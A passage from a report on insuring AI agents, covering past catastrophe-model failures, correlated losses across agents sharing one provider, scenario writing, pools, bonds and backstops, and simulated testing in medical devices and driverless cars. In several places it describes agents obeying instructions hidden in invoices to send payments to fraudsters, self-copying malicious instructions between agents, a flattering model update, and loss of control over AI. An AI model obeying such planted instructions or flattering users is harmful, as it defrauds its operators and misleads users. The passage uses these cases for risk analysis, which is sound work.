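| September 9 | RMS | $40–60 billion |
| October 4 | Property Claim Services, an industry data service | $34.4 billion |

The October figure comes from ISO's *Preliminary Estimate Puts Insured Losses from Hurricane Katrina at $34.4 Billion* (2005). Property Claim Services later raised it to about $41 billion, above the top of every range published in the first five days. As with Hurricane Andrew, these figures test the models' damage and loss steps but not their storm frequencies.

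The largest omission was the flood. Levees failed and water covered about 80 per cent of New Orleans. When RMS raised its estimate to $40–60 billion, it attributed $15 billion to $25 billion of that to the flooding of the city, according to Claims Journal's *RMS* (2005). Verisk's *Through the Eye of the Storm* (2025), in which four AIR staff look back on the storm, describes other gaps:

- After a disaster, builders and materials become scarce and repairs cost more. The models allowed for this "demand surge", but not for enough of it.
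- Hotels with little damage claimed for months of lost business because the whole region had shut down.
- Insurers had entered some buildings wrongly in their data, including the floating casinos at Biloxi, Mississippi.

Holborn adds the cost of handling claims and most losses at sea.

Some of the uncertainty was legal. Standard policies covered wind damage and excluded flood damage, but AIR Worldwide found that insurers were very unsure how much of the water damage they would have to pay for. It therefore estimated the total water damage and left each insurer to assume its own share. Neither a physical model nor a simulation of an AI's behaviour can settle what a contract means.

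Verisk recalls that a newly hired AIR scientist traced the flood by hand from aerial photographs, and that the result came within 5 per cent of the industry's eventual figure. That seems inconsistent with the final modelled loss AIR Worldwide gave its clients, $26.1 billion, about a quarter below even the preliminary industry figure. The numbers may not cover the same losses, but the firm's own recollection after twenty years is weak evidence that its estimate was accurate.

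In July 2004 a simulation provided a warning when emergency officials rehearsed their response to an imaginary Hurricane Pam, whose storm surge poured over the levees and flooded New Orleans. An insurer could have found the losses its model left out by listing everything it might have to pay for under its policies and marking which items the model simulated. Checking a sample of the largest properties it insured would have revealed the problem with the casinos.

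Holborn also warned insurers about using one model both to set prices and to estimate what they owe after a disaster. If the model leaves out floods, the insurer charges too little beforehand and sets aside too little afterwards.

### Cyber insurance and ransomware

Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Its spread between 2019 and 2021 hurt cyber insurers less dramatically than the housing crash hurt AIG, because the losses came as many separate claims.

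Insurers had reason to feel confident. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) notes that their loss ratio, the share of premiums spent on claims, was only 32.4 per cent in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack. Most of the catastrophe estimates Trout collects are for a single enormous event, such as an attack on the American power grid, or for an exceptionally bad year. Neither low claims in one year nor estimates of this kind would predict a steady rise in ordinary extortion.

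The loss ratio for American cyber insurance rose from 44.8 per cent in 2019 to 67.8 per cent in 2020, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best in Insurance Journal's *Insurers Must Totally Reassess Approach to ‘Grim’ Cyber Insurance Market* (2021). For policies that cover only cyber risk, it reached 73 per cent, against an average of 42 per cent over the previous five years. Carrier Management (2021) reported that the average payment on a closed claim rose from $145,000 to $359,000. *Number of US Cyber Insurers, Premiums, and Loss Ratio Grew in 2020* gives figures from the broker Aon, in which premiums rose 21 per cent and the loss ratio rose from 45 to 67 per cent. This implies that losses grew by about 80 per cent in a year.

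Trout gives 40 to 60 per cent as a typical target for loss ratios and treats anything above 90 as a sign of underpricing or unexpectedly high claims, so a ratio of 67.8 per cent is high but not disastrous. But that figure is an average, and insurers' results varied widely. Among the 20 largest cyber insurers in 2020, the best quartile had an average loss ratio of 27 per cent and the worst quartile 101 per cent. The gap had widened from 53 points in 2019 to 74. If the crime wave had been the only cause, it should have affected insurers more evenly, so some had probably chosen their customers or set their terms better. Luck also matters, since a few big claims can greatly change one insurer's loss ratio for the year.

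Trout attributes the surge to the COVID-19 pandemic, which moved staff to poorly secured home computers. On this account, insurers had priced cyber risk well but, like almost everyone, did not foresee the pandemic. S&P Global Market Intelligence found that the loss ratio rose in 2020 for the third year in a row, so the trend began before the pandemic, though the pandemic may still explain why it accelerated. According to Howden's *Cyber Insurance*, a broker's report, ransomware attacks were 170 per cent higher at the end of 2020 than in early 2019.

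Trout and colleagues (2026) put more of the responsibility on the industry. They think insurers might have limited the surge if reinsurers and oversight bodies had demanded minimum security standards earlier, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). An insurer that insisted on multi-factor authentication alone risked losing customers to a less demanding rival.

Insurers could have caught the change by comparing the number and size of ransomware claims with their forecasts every quarter. They did react quickly once the losses came. Premiums rose by 76 per cent in 2021, partly because insurers charged more, and the loss ratio on cyber-only policies fell. The loss ratio on broader policies that include some cyber cover rose again, to 66 per cent, according to *US Cyber Insurers Saw Improved Performance in 2021 as Loss Ratio Drops*. The BIS, an international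 organisation owned by central banks, has since reported that cyber insurance prices are falling again.

### Did nuclear insurers get it right?

Trout and colleagues describe nuclear insurers' pricing as "remarkably accurate" by the 1970s, despite very limited data. They rely on a 1981 study that worked backwards from premiums to estimate that insurers put the chance of a serious accident at about 1 in 400 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 government report, had put the chance of a core meltdown at 1 in 20,000. Trout and colleagues cite a 1992 government paper as proof that the insurers' figure was closer to the truth. If they are right, an insurer might be able to price the example agent's $50 million fraud without having seen one.

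Neither source fully supports the claim. The 1981 study used premiums from that year, two years after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By then American reactors had run for 416 to 517 reactor-years, depending on which ones are included, with one such accident, so an insurer could have arrived at 1 in 400 from that record.

*Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992) is a staff memo from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors. It reports that the risk of core damage had fallen since the 1970s, but that the absolute figures have "large uncertainties". It doesn't discuss insurers.

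An analysis of actual accidents and near misses that the NRC (1982) circulated gives the 1-in-400 figure more support. It implied severe core damage once every 220 to 590 reactor-years, although Three Mile Island was one of the three events that contributed most to that estimate. The NRC (1983) recorded that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, argued that the estimated frequency was thirty times too high. INPO's own calculation allowed for repairs made since the accidents.

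Premiums from before the accident are a fairer test. Wood (1981), in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, examines a calculation that Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner, presented in 1973 at a licensing hearing for the same plant. Insurers charged $1,000 for each million dollars of cover in the highest layer they sold, and 58 per cent of premiums was available for claims:

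0.58 × $1,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = 0.00058, or about 1 in 1,700

Lower layers of coverage had higher premiums. By the same method, these premiums implied about a 1 in 1,060 chance per reactor-year of an accident with $25 million in damage claims, the amount claimed after Three Mile Island. That accident happened after about 500 reactor-years, so the insurers' figure was too low by a factor of two. The Reactor Safety Study implied a chance of 1 in 33,000, too low by a factor of 66.

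The insurers did better than the government, but one accident can't show that their prices were accurate. A single accident in 500 reactor-years is compatible with any rate from about one in 90 reactor-years to one in 20,000. The premiums were also less accurate for smaller accidents. The price of the first million dollars of cover implied about nine accidents of at least that size in 500 reactor-years, but there was only one. The price of the top layer may have been a minimum charge rather than an estimate of risk, since the manager of the insurers' pool said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover.

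Inspection helped insurers distinguish between reactors. Their engineers visited each site and could add a surcharge, and Trout reports that the resulting ratings correlate with the regulator's findings. Inspection probably made the plants safer too. After Three Mile Island, the operators founded INPO to inspect one another's plants and accredit training. Taylor reports that one back-up cooling system became 5 to 100 times as reliable, mainly because of new regulatory requirements, but can't separate the overall effects of the regulator, INPO and the companies. If reactors did become safer overall, premiums that were too low in 1979 may have been high enough by 1990.

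Liability caps mattered at least as much. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited total liability for one accident to $560 million, and private insurers initially covered only $60 million of that. By the time of Three Mile Island they had $140 million of cover available, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance*. No private insurer ever had to price the worst accident in the Reactor Safety Study, which would have caused $14 billion of property damage. In 1980, one accident could have cost the main insurance pool at most $460 million, including damage to the plant. Foreign reinsurers would have paid half, and the rest was about 4 per cent of leading American insurers' annual profits.

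The insurers were also lucky that Three Mile Island released little radiation. A larger release could have used up all $140 million. The cap would have kept the insurers from losing more than that, but it would not have limited the public's losses.

### Simulation, inputs and incentives

The three underpriced risks went wrong in different places:

| Case | Error in the simulation | Error in the inputs | Incentives of the users |
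|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages and AIG | Too few nationwide slumps; no collateral demands | Correlations chosen with little data | Issuers paid for the ratings |
| Katrina | No levee failures; too little demand surge | Buildings entered wrongly | No clear evidence that they mattered |
| Cyber | Scenarios of one huge event, not a rise in ordinary attacks | Claims from before the surge | Competition discouraged strict security rules |

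Omissions from the simulation did the most damage, and they usually make a risk look too small. Wood explains that the Reactor Safety Study estimated the probabilities of only the accident sequences its team had thought of, so any sequence the team missed made the total too low. Similarly, Moody's would have done no better by running a million scenarios if they gave little weight to a nationwide slump.

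When losses are common, insurers learn from claims fairly quickly that their inputs are wrong, which is why cyber insurers could change their prices within a year or two. Bad incentives are harder to correct, because they can lead people to ignore a warning they have already received. AIG, for example, recognised that new subprime CDOs were too risky to guarantee but kept the guarantees it had already written.

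Nuclear insurers survived more because they limited what they promised to pay than because they forecast losses well. A limit protects an insurer even against a failure that nobody has simulated. If the example agent's insurer pays at most $10 million for any one loss, a hijacked payment costs it no more than that, whether the developer estimated its probability at one in 100 million or never considered it. But the limit applies to each policy separately, so it protects the insurer much less if a thousand customers' agents rely on the same AI provider and fail together.

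## Losses that strike many policyholders at once

An insurer cannot learn from tests of a single agent whether its policyholders' losses will all arrive in the same year. Suppose one insurer fully covers 100 companies, each running the example agent at its original volume of a million payments a year. Each company then has a 1 per cent yearly chance of the $50 million fraud. The insurer's expected total loss is 100 × 0.01 × $50 million = $50 million a year, regardless of how the losses are correlated.

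If the frauds are independent, the chance of more than three in a year is 1.8 per cent and the chance of more than four is 0.3 per cent. The 1-in-200 loss is therefore four frauds, or $200 million. If one cause strikes every company at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $5 billion in the other. A $5 billion loss then happens more often than once in 200 years, so the 1-in-200 loss is $5 billion.

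Beyond what premiums cover, the insurer needs $1.5 million of capital per policy if the losses are independent and $49.5 million if they all have the same cause. If investors want a 10 per cent return, that capital costs $150,000 a year per policy for independent losses and $4.95 million for losses with a single cause, on top of an expected loss of $500,000. Leung and colleagues conclude that no customer would pay a premium high enough to cover the shared worst case.

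Testing each agent separately would give the same 1 per cent in both cases, just as studying mortgages one at a time hid the risk of a housing slump. Real portfolios lie somewhere in between, and there a small disagreement can matter enormously:

| Each company's chance of loss from its own causes | Chance of a shared failure that hits all 100 | Expected loss a year | 1-in-200 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
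| 1% | 0 | $50 million | $200 million |
| 0.6% | 0.4% | $50 million | $200 million |
| 0.4% | 0.6% | $50 million | $5 billion |
| 0 | 1% | $50 million | $5 billion |

The 1-in-200-year loss is $200 million if a shared failure happens once in 250 years, but $5 billion if it happens once in 167 years. Nobody has the data to tell those two rates apart. Even at the lower rate, an insurer that satisfied the European capital rule would still face a $5 billion loss once in 250 years.

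A different kind of simulation could partly measure how closely the agents' failures are connected. The insurer could send all 100 agents the same malicious messages and count how often two of them obey the same one. If each agent obeys 1 per cent of the messages and their failures are unrelated, any two agents will both obey about one message in 10,000. If both instead obey one in 200, half the messages that fool one agent also fool the other. The insurer would learn how far an attack could spread, but not how often criminals would launch one.

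### Where shared losses come from

Trout and colleagues describe six sources of accumulation risk:

| Source | How the losses spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | A faulty update reaches every customer | In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering, then reversed the change a week later |
| Cloud company | An outage stops many agents at once | Cyber insurers have modelled such outages for years |
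| Application or tool | One bug affects everyone who uses it | A flaw in Salesforce's agent product could have leaked its customers' data |
| Common weakness | One attack works on agents from several providers | Researchers have built malicious instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent |
| Legal ruling | A court widens liability for a whole class of companies | Unexpected legal changes helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s |
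| Interaction among agents | Agents react to one another and amplify an error | In 2023 users posted Bing Chat's "evil" replies online, and the chatbot picked them up in later conversations |

Provider concentration is the easiest of these to quantify. Trout and colleagues cite figures showing that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have about 80 per cent of the market for the models on which companies build agents, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 60 per cent of cloud computing. The 80 per cent figure should be used with care because the report also describes it as a share of deployments, which is a different measure. An insurer needs to know what share of its total coverage depends on each provider, and it can only learn that by asking its customers.

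Spreading customers across providers helps up to a point. If the 100 companies are split almost evenly among three providers, and each provider independently has a 1 per cent chance of a failure that hits all its customers, the 1-in-200 loss falls from $5 billion to about $1.7 billion. But a large loss happens in about 3 per cent of years instead of 1 per cent, and the benefit disappears if one weakness affects all three providers. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) describes research by Zurich and the University of St. Gallen, which warns that losses can spread even between customers of different providers.

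Many developers keep a second provider as a backup. This helps when a model goes offline, provided the second provider has enough capacity for everyone who switches at once. It helps much less when the model keeps running but has become easier to fool, because the developer may not notice until it has lost money.

Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk is low or manageable for now. Most agents do narrow jobs, and providers replace their software so often that a hidden flaw may not last long enough to cause widespread losses. No common weakness has yet led to a major loss. They expect the risk to grow quickly as companies give agents more important work. They also estimate that no more than 50 people worldwide study failures among interacting agents full time. Red teams mostly test one agent at a time, so simulated evidence is weakest for these failures. A tester can deliberately corrupt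 one agent's output and see whether the others catch the error or pass it on, but agents from competing companies are rarely tested together.

The insurance industry has begun to treat shared failures as a serious problem. The broker Aon has warned that failures at major technology providers could expose insurers to systemic losses, as Visavadia (2026) reported in *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re adds in a white paper, described by Bolivar in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, that such losses could spread quickly across industries and borders and are hard to model with existing methods. In *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, the insurer Chubb tells customers that dependence on outside AI suppliers is one of six ways in which AI makes losses larger, more connected and less certain.

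### Building a scenario without a history

When there are no past losses to study, insurers write a scenario and work out what it would cost them. A usable scenario needs an event, a way for it to spread, a list of affected policies, a loss and a probability. Here is one for the 100 companies:

| Part | Scenario | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An update makes the agent more likely to obey instructions hidden in invoices | Earlier faulty updates; tests of old and new versions |
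| Spread | 60 companies use this provider, and 45 of them install the update automatically | The insurer's records |
| Affected policies | Fraudsters reach 9 of the 45 before the provider reverses the update | Judgement |
| Loss | Payment checks stop 6 of the 9 frauds, so 3 companies lose $50 million each, or $150 million in total | Simulation of the checks |
| Probability | Once in 50 years | Judgement |

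The scenario adds $3 million a year to the insurer's expected losses ($150 million ÷ 50). If the provider reversed the update so slowly that fraudsters reached all 45 companies, 15 frauds would succeed and the loss would be $750 million. The provider's reaction time therefore matters as much as anything a behaviour simulation could measure, so the insurer could ask how long past reversals took.

American insurers already do this for terrorism. Each year, as part of the federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, officials describe an imaginary attack and ask insurers what it would cost them. The 2024 scenario was a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium-137, exploding at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The description includes the wind speed and the neighbourhoods under the plume, so each insurer can check which of its policies fall inside the area.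 Officials ask only for the loss, so an insurer can use the answer to see whether it would survive the attack, but would also need a probability to set a premium.

Trout and colleagues suggest that the officials could choose an attack involving AI for one of these exercises. In July 2026 they wrote that the industry still had to develop formal AI catastrophe scenarios, and called on the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, British regulators and modelling firms such as Verisk and Moody's to begin. They want each scenario to include estimates of the 1-in-100 or 1-in-250-year loss and of the capital it would use up, as Lloyd's and the Cambridge centre have done for cyberattacks.

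Financial authorities have since taken some steps in this direction. Rees (2026) reports, in *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, that the Bank is considering such a test. The G7 finance ministers have approved drills simulating attacks that use advanced AI, and Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, notes that the planned scenarios closely resemble the cyber catastrophes that insurers model. Such exercises can reveal how a failure would spread from one institution to another. They are designed to test whether institutions can cope with a failure, rather than to estimate how likely it is, so insurers will probably have to supply the probabilities themselves.

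### Separating scenario writers from underwriters

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to get those probabilities. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. An analyst who studies only past losses gives the other two groups no weight. Carpenter and colleagues call this the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst possible.

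Their remedy is a repeated exchange between two separate groups:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a charity or a government body, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, the people who assess and price risks for insurers, estimate its probability and its cost.
3. The underwriters also revise their estimates as real events occur.
4. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story, and writes another.

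Keeping the two groups apart is sensible because a writer who has spent weeks making a disaster believable may come to think it likely. It also leaves the writers free to describe events that an underwriter would dismiss as impossible to price. Carpenter and colleagues want the stories to include the disaster's causes and the missed chances to prevent it. In the faulty update scenario, these details would show the insurer that waiting a day to install updates could have saved some of the 45 companies.

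The simplest version of their mathematics is a standard insurance model called a compound Poisson process. If *N* catastrophes happen in a period and the losses are Z₁, Z₂ and so on, the total is:

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

The expected annual loss is still frequency multiplied by average cost, so the faulty update contributes $3 million. Suppose the writers then describe a cloud outage that the underwriters expect once every 20 years at a cost of $400 million. It adds $20 million, for a total of $23 million a year. If neither event has ever happened, an estimate based only on past losses would be zero. A fuller version of the model adds gradual gains and losses between catastrophes and lets analysts combine several categories of risk.

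The simple model assumes that catastrophes occur at a constant average rate, that one doesn't make another more likely, and that the sizes of the losses are unrelated. AI losses could violate all three assumptions. Companies are using more agents every year, and a fraud that works will attract imitators. Carpenter and colleagues extend the model to risks that change over time, but their version still requires a finite average loss, which is hard to establish for disasters with no obvious upper limit.

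An underwriter has to price the whole class of attacks that a scenario represents, because the chance of a bomb at one particular corner in Atlanta is practically zero. People may disagree about how wide that class is, and Carpenter and colleagues leave open how much detail is enough to estimate an event's frequency and severity. The scenarios an insurer adds together also mustn't overlap. If the cloud outage takes an AI provider offline, and another scenario covers the provider going offline for any reason, the insurer counts some losses twice.

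Carpenter and colleagues support their proposal with a mathematical model and accept that it can't remove the uncertainty about events nobody has imagined. The proposal's value also depends on whether underwriters can judge the probability of something they have never seen, and the history of nuclear premiums is only weak evidence that they can. A published estimate would at least give other experts something specific to dispute, and the cost of a scenario is easier to check than its probability.

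### How much private insurers can carry

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about $50 billion and almost none above that. Their example of a smaller catastrophe is the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty security update disabled computers around the world and cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. Their examples of larger ones are a terrorist attack with a biological weapon developed using AI, and a loss of control over advanced AI systems.

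Trout and colleagues describe the $50 billion threshold as a rule of thumb. Hurricane Katrina, which cost insurers about $41 billion, suggests that the figure is reasonable for the industry as a whole. But the $50 billion refers to total damage, and insurers would pay only the insured part. A much smaller loss could also ruin individual companies, as Hurricane Andrew did. An insurer that had sold the 100 policies could fail after a $5 billion loss that would barely affect the rest of the industry.

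Growth in the market would make the $50 billion line easier to reach. Trout and colleagues believe coverage limits for a single company could rise from tens of millions of dollars today to billions by 2030. Ten customers with $5 billion of cover each, all dependent on one provider, would be enough to reach the line.

Insurers can also make a disaster worse by withdrawing coverage afterwards. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost the United States about $150 billion in today's money, only about $56 billion of it from deaths and damaged property. Insurers then excluded terrorism from many policies. Airlines and builders couldn't meet the insurance conditions in their loans, and flights and construction projects stopped until the federal government stepped in. Trout and colleagues fear that an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could likewise cost the American economy several trillion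 dollars over five years. That estimate is very rough because it draws on studies of cyber catastrophes.

### Pools, bonds and state backstops

Several arrangements could cover losses that ordinary insurers can't, and each needs different evidence before it can begin:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Evidence needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual pool | The members, for one another | Audits and incident records that allow fair contributions | Members may all suffer the same failure |
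| Catastrophe bond | Investors | A trigger that everyone can observe, and its probability | The bond may pay nothing after a real loss |
| State backstop | Taxpayers, above a threshold | A legal definition of the event and a count of insured losses | Companies have less reason to prevent disasters |

A mutual pool is an insurer owned by its customers. Trout and colleagues suggest one for the leading AI developers, modelled on the mutual that insures American nuclear plants. Members would have good reason to inspect one another and to pay for safety research, since each would share the cost of the others' accidents. They could also show an assessor confidential test results that they wouldn't give to an outside insurer, so a pool would be well placed to use simulated evidence.

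But pooling doesn't make losses independent. A pool of three developers would spread the cost of one developer's accident, but an attack that worked on all their models would hit every member at once. Leung and colleagues think pools are most plausible in industries whose members use AI in similar ways. Similar members are easier to assess but also more likely to fail together. Leung and colleagues therefore expect a pool to pay for ordinary losses itself and buy reinsurance for the largest ones, which would leave the reinsurers exposed to a shared catastrophe.

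A catastrophe bond moves some of the risk to investors. They put money into a trust and receive a high rate of interest, but lose some or all of the money if a specified disaster happens. Because the full amount is already in the trust, the insurer doesn't have to worry about whether the investors can pay. Holding the full amount in trust is expensive, and such bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of cyber cover.

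The trigger for a hurricane bond can be a measurement such as wind speed. Leung and colleagues explain that AI model failures have no comparable scale of severity, and say that no AI catastrophe bond has appeared because there is no accepted trigger. A bond might, for example, pay when a provider is offline for 24 hours. If a faulty update led 100 agents to send money to fraudsters while the provider's service ran normally, the insurer would lose $5 billion and the bond would pay nothing. A trigger based on total claims would match the loss better, but investors would have to estimate those claims. Because investors know far less about the models than the developers do, Trout and colleagues doubt that bond prices would reveal much about the risk.

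A state backstop requires the least agreement about probability, because taxpayers accept the risk that nobody can price. Trout and colleagues point to the current American system for nuclear accidents, in which private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. If the same layers applied to AI, insurers would pay $500 million of a $5 billion loss and AI companies would pay the other $4.5 billion. If the loss were $50 billion, the government would be responsible for $36.5 billion of it.

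A government backstop's design affects how careful companies remain. According to Trout and colleagues, the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest surplus, whereas the terrorism programme is a subsidy, and there is evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. An AI backstop could require developers to pay a premium, meet security standards and report incidents. The government could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of AI models, which no private assessor could obtain.

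CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop of this kind for AI and introduce it in stages. Leung and colleagues expect such a backstop to be the last arrangement to appear, because no shared AI loss has yet been large enough to force politicians to act. They are probably right about the politics, but waiting would weaken the government's bargaining position. If it promises cover in advance, it can demand tests and incident reports in return. It loses most of that bargaining power once a disaster has left companies unable to operate without its help.

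## When regulators accept simulated tests

Regulators of medical devices and driverless cars already accept simulated tests as part of the evidence that a product is safe. In both fields, the manufacturer has to show that the simulation matches physical measurements, and the regulator decides how close the match has to be.

### Medical devices

The maker of an artificial hip can use a computer model to calculate where the metal is likely to crack. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives many such calculations. In 2021 it complained that they "often lack a clear rationale for why models can be considered credible", as Lenz reported in the commentary *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2022). The FDA's final guidance of the same title (2023) recommends a way to supply that rationale.

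The method comes largely from V&V 40, a standard written by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). It has four main parts:

1. State the question that someone has to decide, and what the simulation will contribute to the answer.
2. Judge the simulation's influence, meaning how much of the decision rests on it and how much on other evidence.
3. Judge how much harm would follow if the decision were wrong.
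4. Set the amount of proof in proportion to the influence and the harm, then collect it.

ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018) states that a model's credibility should be "commensurate" with both the reliance on it and the consequences of a mistake. The same simulation can therefore be good enough for one decision but not for another.

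ASME's *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026) applies the method to the tibial tray of a knee implant, a plate that sits on top of the shin bone and comes in several sizes. The simulation identifies the size most likely to break under repeated loading, which the maker then puts through a physical fatigue test. A wrong answer could send a weaker size to patients untested, but the physical test still shows how strong the chosen tray is. If the maker dropped that test and relied on calculated stresses alone, the simulation would have much more influence and require much more proof.

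The maker has to verify that the software solves its equations correctly, validate it by comparing its results with measurements, and explain how closely the conditions of those measurements resemble those in a patient. The FDA distinguishes validation from calibration, in which a modeller adjusts the model until it fits known data. A good fit after calibration is weaker evidence than validation, as it is for hurricane models.

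V&V 40 doesn't specify how much proof is enough. ASME (2018) describes it as a framework for "sound engineering judgment", not a quantitative method. That leaves room for disagreement, so worked examples are useful. The FDA and industry have completed one, a mock application for a system of spinal screws, which MDIC's *Computational Modeling and Simulation (CM&S) for Medical Devices* presents as a blueprint for manufacturers.

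The 2023 guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms. It doesn't apply to standalone AI models, as MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* points out. In January 2025 the FDA proposed a similar procedure, also based on influence and consequence, for AI models that produce evidence about drugs. An AI agent that pays invoices is very different from both kinds of model, but V&V 40's own committee considers the method general enough for other disciplines.

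### Driverless vehicles

The European Union has had rules on simulated tests of driverless vehicles since 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lists traffic situations that a vehicle must handle, such as another car cutting in or a stationary obstacle appearing when the car ahead changes lane. A manufacturer may use simulation for part of the evidence if it shows that its "virtual toolchain", the whole set of simulation software and data, is credible. The regulation breaks credibility down into five properties, which have fairly close equivalents for the example agent:

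| Property | What the vehicle maker has to show | Equivalent for the example agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the simulator can reproduce, and the risks of relying on it | It can simulate a software timeout but not a phone call from the bank |
| Accuracy | How closely its results match real data | It reproduces the known rate of duplicate payments |
| Correctness | Its data and algorithms are sound | The grader recognises a duplicate payment |
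| Usability | The staff have the necessary training and experience | The testers understand the accounting software |
| Fitness for purpose | It suits this vehicle and its operating conditions | The invoices resemble those of this company's suppliers |

Track tests provide the data for the accuracy check. Suppose a car cuts in front of the test vehicle on a track, and the vehicle stops 2 metres short of it. If the simulator predicts 2.1 metres for the same manoeuvre, and does about as well on a range of others, the manufacturer has some reason to trust it on thousands of variations in speed and distance. The manufacturer doesn't have the same reason to trust it in heavy rain if every track test was dry. Road tests can reveal situations that nobody thought to simulate, and manufacturers have to keep reporting certain incidents after the vehicle is in service.

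The main recent change to the EU regulation is an amendment on self-parking cars. It took effect on March 24, 2026, added technical requirements for these cars, and is meant to move them from small pilots to mass-market approval, according to ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking*.

The United Nations vehicle forum made a larger change on June 24, 2026, when it adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers must submit a safety case, use validated virtual tests and monitor vehicles in service, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two parallel texts. Regulation 185 (UNECE, 2026) is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and the other text is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.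 Both combine simulation with track and road tests.

The law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describes the approach as "safety assurance" and contrasts it with explicit performance metrics. The approach suits a technology that changes quickly, but it gives the officials who read the safety case a lot of discretion. Two officials could reasonably disagree about whether a simulator that is off by 10 centimetres is accurate enough.

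### One operator's predictions and its later record

Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, published predictions from simulation when its cars had driven relatively few miles without a human driver. In 2021 its researchers reconstructed ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver at a time with the company's software. When the software replaced the driver whose unexpected move had led to the crash, it avoided every collision. Waymo reported that when the software replaced the other driver, it avoided 82 per cent of collisions and made another 10 per cent less severe. In the remaining 8 per cent, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

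In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues looked more closely at 16 of these cases in which the software had to brake or swerve urgently. The software avoided 12 of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent. A simulated human who was sober and watching the danger avoided 10 and reduced the risk by 84 per cent. All four researchers worked for Waymo. The sample is also very small, so avoiding 12 of 16 collisions is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 48 to 93 per cent.

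Insurance claims provide a later check. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. Jang's *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, 88 and 92 per cent fewer than for human drivers. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. Human drivers would have had about 25 injury claims over that distance, so the reduction is unlikely to be luck. But with only two injury claims, the true reduction could be between about 70 and 99 per cent.

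Crash reports cover many more miles. Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which runs to June 2026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made a separate comparison using reports from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) includes only crashes that a person would normally report to the police.

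| Evidence | Driverless miles | What it counts | Compared with human drivers | Waymo's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Property damage claims | 88% fewer | 9 |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Injury claims | 92% fewer | 2 |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Crashes a person would report | 68% fewer | 64 |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | About 180 |
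| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer | About 3 |

The simulation was right that serious injuries would fall sharply, but comparing its 93 per cent with the real 95 per cent can't show how accurate it was, because the two figures measure different things. The simulated figure is the fall in injury risk once a dangerous situation has arisen, in 16 crashes from one Arizona suburb. The real figure is the fall in serious crashes per mile across five urban areas, so it also reflects the dangerous situations that the cars never got into. The software has also changed many times since 2022.

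The types of crash are a better test of the simulation. It suggested that the software would avoid most collisions but could do little about being hit from behind. In Waymo's later record, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent below the human rate, while rear-end crashes were only 48 per cent below it and made up nearly half of the total. The match isn't exact, because the rear-end category includes crashes in which the Waymo car hit the vehicle in front, but it is still fairly good evidence that the simulation reproduced a real pattern.

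Simulations of old human crashes can't reveal mistakes that only the software would make. Reconstructing a drunk driver's crash, for example, wouldn't show that the software misreads an unusual road sign. To find such mistakes, Waymo relies on other tests and on driving on public roads. Its cars have now driven nearly the 300 million miles that RAND's researchers thought necessary to compare death rates, but the software has changed many times over those miles.

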